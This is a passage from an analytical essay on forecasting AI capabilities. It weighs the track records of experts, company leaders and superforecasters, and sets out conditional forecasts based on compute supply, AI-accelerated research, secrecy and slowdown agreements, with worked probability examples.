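Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a chatbot is easy to try, and that having an account is very different from reorganising a company. This is reasonable, and it explains how revenue could surge while most companies saw no change in profit. A few heavy users, especially programmers, can pay for a lot of AI. Even $115 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Still, the revenue matters for capability forecasts because it helps pay for the next generation of chips. Slow diffusion was supposed to limit that revenue, but so far it hasn't.

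Earlier forecasts had the opposite errors. A 2023 analysis for Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. A rule that technical people always exaggerate AI's commercial success would have fit those forecasts but not the ones for 2025.

### The certainty trough

STS scholars often ask who benefits from a prediction before they ask whether it is right. This is sensible with company leaders who need investors. But comparing the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 with what happened can show whether discounting forecasts from people with a stake in them leads to better predictions.

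In his study of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that people's certainty about a missile's accuracy depended on their distance from the work. Engineers who built guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the test results. Officials who were committed to the missile programme but didn't do the technical work had the fewest doubts. Opponents of the programme, including supporters of bombers, had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because the committed officials are at the lowest point on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

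The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested this idea on climate models in the 1990s and found a more complicated pattern. People who build climate models know the models' weaknesses, but they have also invested years of their careers in them, which gives them a reason to believe in the models. Some became less critical of the models than scientists who worked with observations.

LEAP's data show no obvious trough. Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists gave similar median forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. But MacKenzie's idea is about how certain people are, which medians don't measure. LEAP also asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, so the Forecasting Research Institute could test for the trough by comparing how wide each group's ranges are. Even a clear trough would show only who was most confident, not whether their forecasts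 were accurate.

### The AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a related argument about forecasters in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its members use the same forums, follow the same career advice, read one another's forecasts and compete for the same prizes. Many then take jobs in companies, universities and government. Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforce one another, making the community's shared moral convictions hard to separate from its claims about the future.

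This matters for anyone who averages forecasts. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 421 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 3.3. A survey of people who read the same newsletter may therefore contain much less independent judgement than its size suggests.

But shared beliefs don't necessarily make a group wrong. In LEAP, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these experts less weight to match the invited group, the overall results didn't change meaningfully. The AI Digest forecasters, who were closer to this community than most people, predicted several benchmarks almost exactly. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important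 problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%, perhaps because the forecasters worried about AI themselves and overestimated how many others did.

### Company leaders and superforecasters

Todd's most surprising conclusion is that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a good rule was to expect it in six to 18 months. That is a timing score of 1 (exactly right) to 3 (quite late). The leaders' forecasts were still much closer than the AI researchers' date of 2054.

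AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI, gave a less favorable assessment. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, it marked four as failures: Hinton's about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success was the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

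Todd and the Ledger can both be right. A prediction that comes true a year late misses its deadline but may still be more useful than one that is off by decades. The Ledger's selection probably makes leaders look less accurate, because the most publicized predictions tend to be the boldest. But Todd's rule should also be checked against a complete list of leaders' predictions before anyone relies on it, since people may better remember the ones that came close.

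The Navier–Stokes problem shows what a reader could lose by ignoring what companies say. In 2025, LEAP panellists who gave a high chance of AI solving a Millennium problem often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within a year or a year and a half. Panellists who gave low chances generally didn't mention his statement or dismissed what companies said. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months after the statement. Hassabis was slightly too optimistic about the date and wrong about the company, but he was much closer than those who ignored him. Similarly, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

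Superforecasters had less reason to exaggerate and a good record on other subjects, but they erred in the opposite direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave much lower chances than subject experts to the AI progress that followed. Experts gave a 21% chance to the scores that models later reached on the MATH mathematics benchmark, while superforecasters gave 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, including ones about climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

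Superforecasters' usual methods may explain the difference. In geopolitics, forecasters often do well by starting from how rarely something has happened before and doubting dramatic change. That approach works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. Superforecasters may also be learning, since in 2026 their forecasts for METR's time horizon were slightly higher than the experts'. So Todd's ranking, which puts superforecasters furthest from the truth, holds for several important questions but not all.

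Readers who ignored every forecast from an interested party would have predicted capabilities badly in these two years. Todd suggests instead multiplying a company leader's timeline by between one and three, which corrects for optimism while keeping whatever the leader knows about unreleased models. The right multiplier probably depends on the question. Companies can test a new model on mathematics before anyone else sees it, but Altman's prediction about agents joining the workforce suggests that they have no such advantage in predicting when a hospital or a bank will reorganise its work.

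## Which institutional variables should a forecaster condition on?

Most of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 gave a single number or date. Each contained guesses about what investors, chip makers and governments would do, but readers couldn't see those guesses or adjust the forecast when one proved wrong. A conditional forecast makes the guesses explicit by using the form "if X holds, then Y by this date", with a probability for X.

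### The method and three tests

The forecaster first lists possible states of the world, such as fast and slow growth in computing power, chosen so that exactly one will come true. The chance of a capability *Y* by a given date is then

P(*Y*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*Y* | *s*)

where *s* stands for each state in turn and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose fast growth has a 70% chance, and the capability has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if growth is fast and 20% if it is slow. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. If investors later pull out and slow growth becomes certain, the forecast falls to 20%, and nobody has to start again.

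Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach because officials need to know what their choices would change. A minister told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely.

A forecaster can't condition on everything, so a variable should pass three tests:

1. It changes an input to the forecast by enough to move the date noticeably.
2. It could change within the forecast period.
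3. People can observe it, or an early sign of it, before the capability arrives.

Rough arithmetic is enough for the first test. A variable with a 10% chance of delaying a capability by one year moves the average date by only about five weeks, while a 40% chance of a three-year delay moves it by more than a year. The second test excludes causes that are important but stable. Competition between AI companies has probably driven much of the growth in compute, but a trend measured while they were competing already includes that effect. A variable that fails only the third test can still widen the range of dates, but forecasters can't use it to update their forecasts.

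### Money, chips and electricity

Financing, chip supply and electricity affect a forecast by limiting how fast companies can add computing power, and the tightest limit determines the growth rate. If investors would pay for compute to grow fourfold a year, but chip makers could supply only enough for threefold growth and power companies could connect only enough for 2.5-fold, compute would grow 2.5-fold. More money would not raise that rate until it had paid for new power lines.

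Financing can change fastest, because leading AI companies still depend on outside money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. Anthropic's initial public offering that month was the largest on record, worth about $81 billion according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That sum would pay for about six weeks of the data-centre spending that Morgan Stanley expects across the industry.

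Share prices are a noisy guide to this. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. A forecaster who revised a date after each swing would have moved it back and forth for no good reason. Companies' published capital spending plans are a better indicator, because they determine how many chips arrive a year or two later.

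Chips and electricity change more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. They used about 485 in 2025, which implies growth of about 16% a year. Training compute can grow much faster, because training uses only part of the electricity and newer chips do more computation per watt. But the agency reports delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support. Signed grid connection agreements, building permits and chip delivery times are therefore more informative than announcements of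 new data centres.

Anyone forecasting when Chinese companies will reach an AI capability should condition on how well US export controls work. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). The controls matter much less for forecasting when any company will first reach a capability, since the leading developers are American. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, could delay those developers too. Even a 3% chance of a five-year delay would push back the average date by about eight weeks.

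### What happens if compute growth slows?

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay longer time horizons. They began with two trends from 2019 to 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute OpenAI used for research and development, including training runs and experiments, also grew at a steady exponential rate.

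They then made two main assumptions. The first is that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

The other is about where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on the compute *E* that researchers use for experiments, and that new ideas can become harder to find as algorithms improve:

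d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency becomes constant once the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

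Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, and that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. The forecaster needs only the past ratio of the two growth rates, not the separate values of λ, β and γ.

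A slowdown therefore causes a longer delay than it first appears to. If effective compute grows 21.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.0 years. Halving the growth rate of compute alone, from 3.6-fold to about 1.9-fold a year, raises this to 3.8 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the same increase takes 6.0 years.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models within each family differ mainly in how much compute went into them. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, accounting for about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they corrected for models that had not divided their compute well between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer,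 though the largest models gained somewhat less. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The projection is based on OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing costs, as reported by *The Information*. In it, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The slowdown hardly delays capabilities due before 2028, but it delays more distant ones longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

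Whitfill and colleagues also checked two of their simplifications. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, and halving compute growth would still reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45%. Allowing for diminishing returns to compute lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

By late 2026 the model's main premise looked doubtful. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Compute growth had not sped up to match. The model also assumes that only compute limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to speed it up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and Whitfill and Tom Cunningham modelled that possibility in a July 2026 paper that METR describes on its website.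 The 2025 result is still useful for estimating how much a compute slowdown would matter if people keep doing most of the research, but its dates are probably too late.

### What companies train for

Companies also choose which abilities to improve with the compute they have, as OpenAI did when it moved to reasoning models.

A change of this kind may raise growth only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and its share grows tenfold a year, it reaches 50% after 1.7 years. From then on, it can't grow much faster than the company's total compute.

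This variable passes the first two tests easily, but outsiders can only partly observe it. They rarely know how a company divides its training compute, and the scores that would show a slowdown are becoming less reliable. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A forecaster can deal with this by making separate forecasts for programming, mathematics and open-ended work, and watching whether the gaps between them widen.

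### AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, forecasters could ignore the share of AI research that AI does, because it was too small to matter. That changed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

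METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is for capabilities on well-specified tasks, so the doubt about checkable and open-ended work applies here too. It is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures below. The last column shows how long a 3.0-year wait would last if the whole industry sped up by that much and stayed at the new pace.

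| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.0) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1× to 2.9× | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 2.1 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.3) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

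METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, only faster growth in training compute could have produced a lasting acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

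Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of possible bottlenecks. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled that check midway. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

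METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the removals. Its account is still better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR saw the data and could say that something was missing. However, the account covers only one company, and the public has to trust METR's judgement for the most important step.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how much researchers get done. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.) If algorithms contribute 60% of progress and compute 40%, and compute growth stays the same, algorithmic progress has to be 2.7 times as fast to double the total, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of 2.7,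 or about sevenfold. Cotra guesses that the true speed-up in researchers' work is about tenfold, because good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

That number is much higher than earlier estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for engineers at 1.6-fold and the effect on overall progress at only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Forecasters who relied on such figures would have left automation out of their forecasts or given it a minor role.

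Employees' estimates don't settle the question. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12x. In a METR survey, AI users reported a median speed-up of 3x but a median gain in the value of their work of between 1.4x and 2x, and METR expected speed to overstate value. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

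Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that companies take on different work when they have AI, so AI's share of the work can rise without the original work going faster. For example, an engineer might have an agent build ten charts that nobody would otherwise have wanted.

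The rate of model improvement is therefore the better indicator, provided it includes unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues also suggest rethinking slower forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish its own measurements of AI's share of that work and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### What outsiders can't see

METR's report also shows how secrecy affects a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, when Mythos was released, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Including the unreleased models made that reading hard to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9-fold.

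Anthropic's public and private statements differed in emphasis as well. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

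Secrecy affects what forecasters know more than it affects AI progress. If the best unreleased model is six months ahead of the best public one, a forecast based on public scores will be about six months late in dating the first model with a given capability, but roughly right about when customers can first use one. Forecasters should say which date they are forecasting and widen their range for the starting level of capability. Secrecy can also slow other companies by keeping good methods from them, but outsiders can seldom tell by how much.

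### Laws and agreements to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of one another. Neither the employees' statement nor the developers' endorsements had yet bound anyone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

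After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, but that they would still need Trump's signature.

An agreement could restrict how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish how they divide their compute. In their example, capability research's share of compute falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half goes to serving customers. They consider basic logging too easy to cheat, but think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

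Cutting the share from 66% to 20% divides the compute for capability research by 3.3. If total compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, capability research would regain its old level of compute in about 11 months (ln 3.3 / ln 3.6 = 0.93 years). A one-time cut therefore delays progress by about a year but doesn't lower its long-run growth rate. Lowering that rate would require the permitted share to keep falling or total compute to grow more slowly.

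Conditioning on an agreement can also mislead a forecaster, because companies and governments are more likely to reach one if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of an agreement is 40% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Learning that an agreement was reached then raises the probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%.

| | Chance of the capability with an agreement | Chance without one |
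|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 50% | 70% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 20% |
| Overall | 42% | 40% |

The agreement makes the capability less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But the capability is still slightly more likely overall in worlds with an agreement, because 80% of those worlds have fast progress. A forecaster who wants to know what an agreement would do has to compare worlds where progress was equally fast beforehand. The best indicators are a published text and audited compute figures. Speeches in favour of slowing down are weak evidence that anyone will slow down.

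### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. The forecaster wants to know when effective compute will reach 10,000 times its level at the end of 2026, and considers two scenarios:

- **Fast compute (60%):** effective compute grows 21.6-fold a year, and the median wait is 3.0 years.
- **Slow compute (40%):** compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress slows in proportion, and the median wait is 6.0 years.

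The forecaster is also unsure of the date within each scenario, and treats the logarithm of the wait as normally distributed, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 1.5. In the fast scenario, for example, the wait has about a two-thirds chance of being between 2.0 and 4.5 years.

| By the end of | If compute growth is fast | If it is slow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% | 0.3% | 10% |
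| 2029 | 50% | 4% | 32% |
| 2030 | 76% | 16% | 52% |
| 2032 | 96% | 50% | 77% |
| 2034 | 99% | 76% | 90% |

The combined median is late 2030, only about a year later than in the fast scenario. The date by which the target is 90% likely to be reached moves more, from about the start of 2032 in the fast scenario to the end of 2034 in the combined forecast.

Now suppose several large technology companies cut their spending plans, and the forecaster thinks this is three times as likely in the slow scenario as in the fast one. The odds of slow growth rise from 40:60 to 120:60, or a probability of 67%. The chance of reaching the target by the end of 2030 falls from 52% to 36%, and the median moves to late 2031.

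The timing of a slowdown also matters. If growth stayed fast until the end of 2028 and then halved, it would already be two-thirds of the way to the target. The last third would take two years instead of one, for a total of 4.0 years, compared with 6.0 if growth had halved at the start.

This example leaves out automation. If AI doubled the pace in both scenarios, every wait would halve and the combined median would move about two years earlier, to late 2028. That shift is comparable to the three years between the medians of the fast and slow scenarios, so a real forecast should include automation as well as compute.

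### Too many variables?

Anyone who knows the history of Cotra's biological anchors may suspect that extra variables just give forecasters more ways to reach the date they wanted. Seven variables with two states each have 128 combinations, too many for anyone to estimate each one's probability with much care. If the forecaster could also multiply or divide the wait by 1.2 for each variable, a three-year forecast could become anything from ten months to almost eleven years.

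This is a good objection to adding variables after the event or without numbers. It has less force if the forecaster publishes the states, their probabilities and the indicators in advance, and later scores the forecasts. Brier scores can measure the accuracy of both parts of the forecast, though a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. The forecaster should also publish a plain extrapolation of the trend, and drop any variable that doesn't improve on it over many forecasts.

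Combining variables that act on the same input also helps. Three variables worth their own scenarios remain after the tests, which makes eight combinations if each has two states.

| Candidate | What it changes | What to watch | How to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, chips and electricity | Growth in compute | Spending plans, delivery times, grid connections | One shared set of scenarios |
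| Automation of AI research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Rate of improvement, including unreleased models | Its own scenarios |
| Binding law or agreement | Compute for capability research | Published text, audited compute figures | Its own scenarios |
| What companies train for | Which abilities improve | Gaps between fields | Separate forecasts for each ability |
| Secrecy | Knowledge of the starting level | Disclosures, outside reviews | A wider range |

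A forecaster of capability can leave out many other institutional variables. Rules about how hospitals or employers may use AI mainly affect diffusion, so they belong in forecasts of use. They would affect capability only if they reduced revenue enough to slow spending on chips, and a forecaster would see that in the spending plans anyway. National attitudes to technology and company leaders' visions of the future may be underlying causes, but they usually change slowly, and nobody knows how to convert them into a growth rate.

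Dramatic news about individuals rarely passes the first test either. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang in November, less than two weeks after he resigned, Kahn called it the biggest news of the week. His brief absence can hardly have changed how many chips the company could make.
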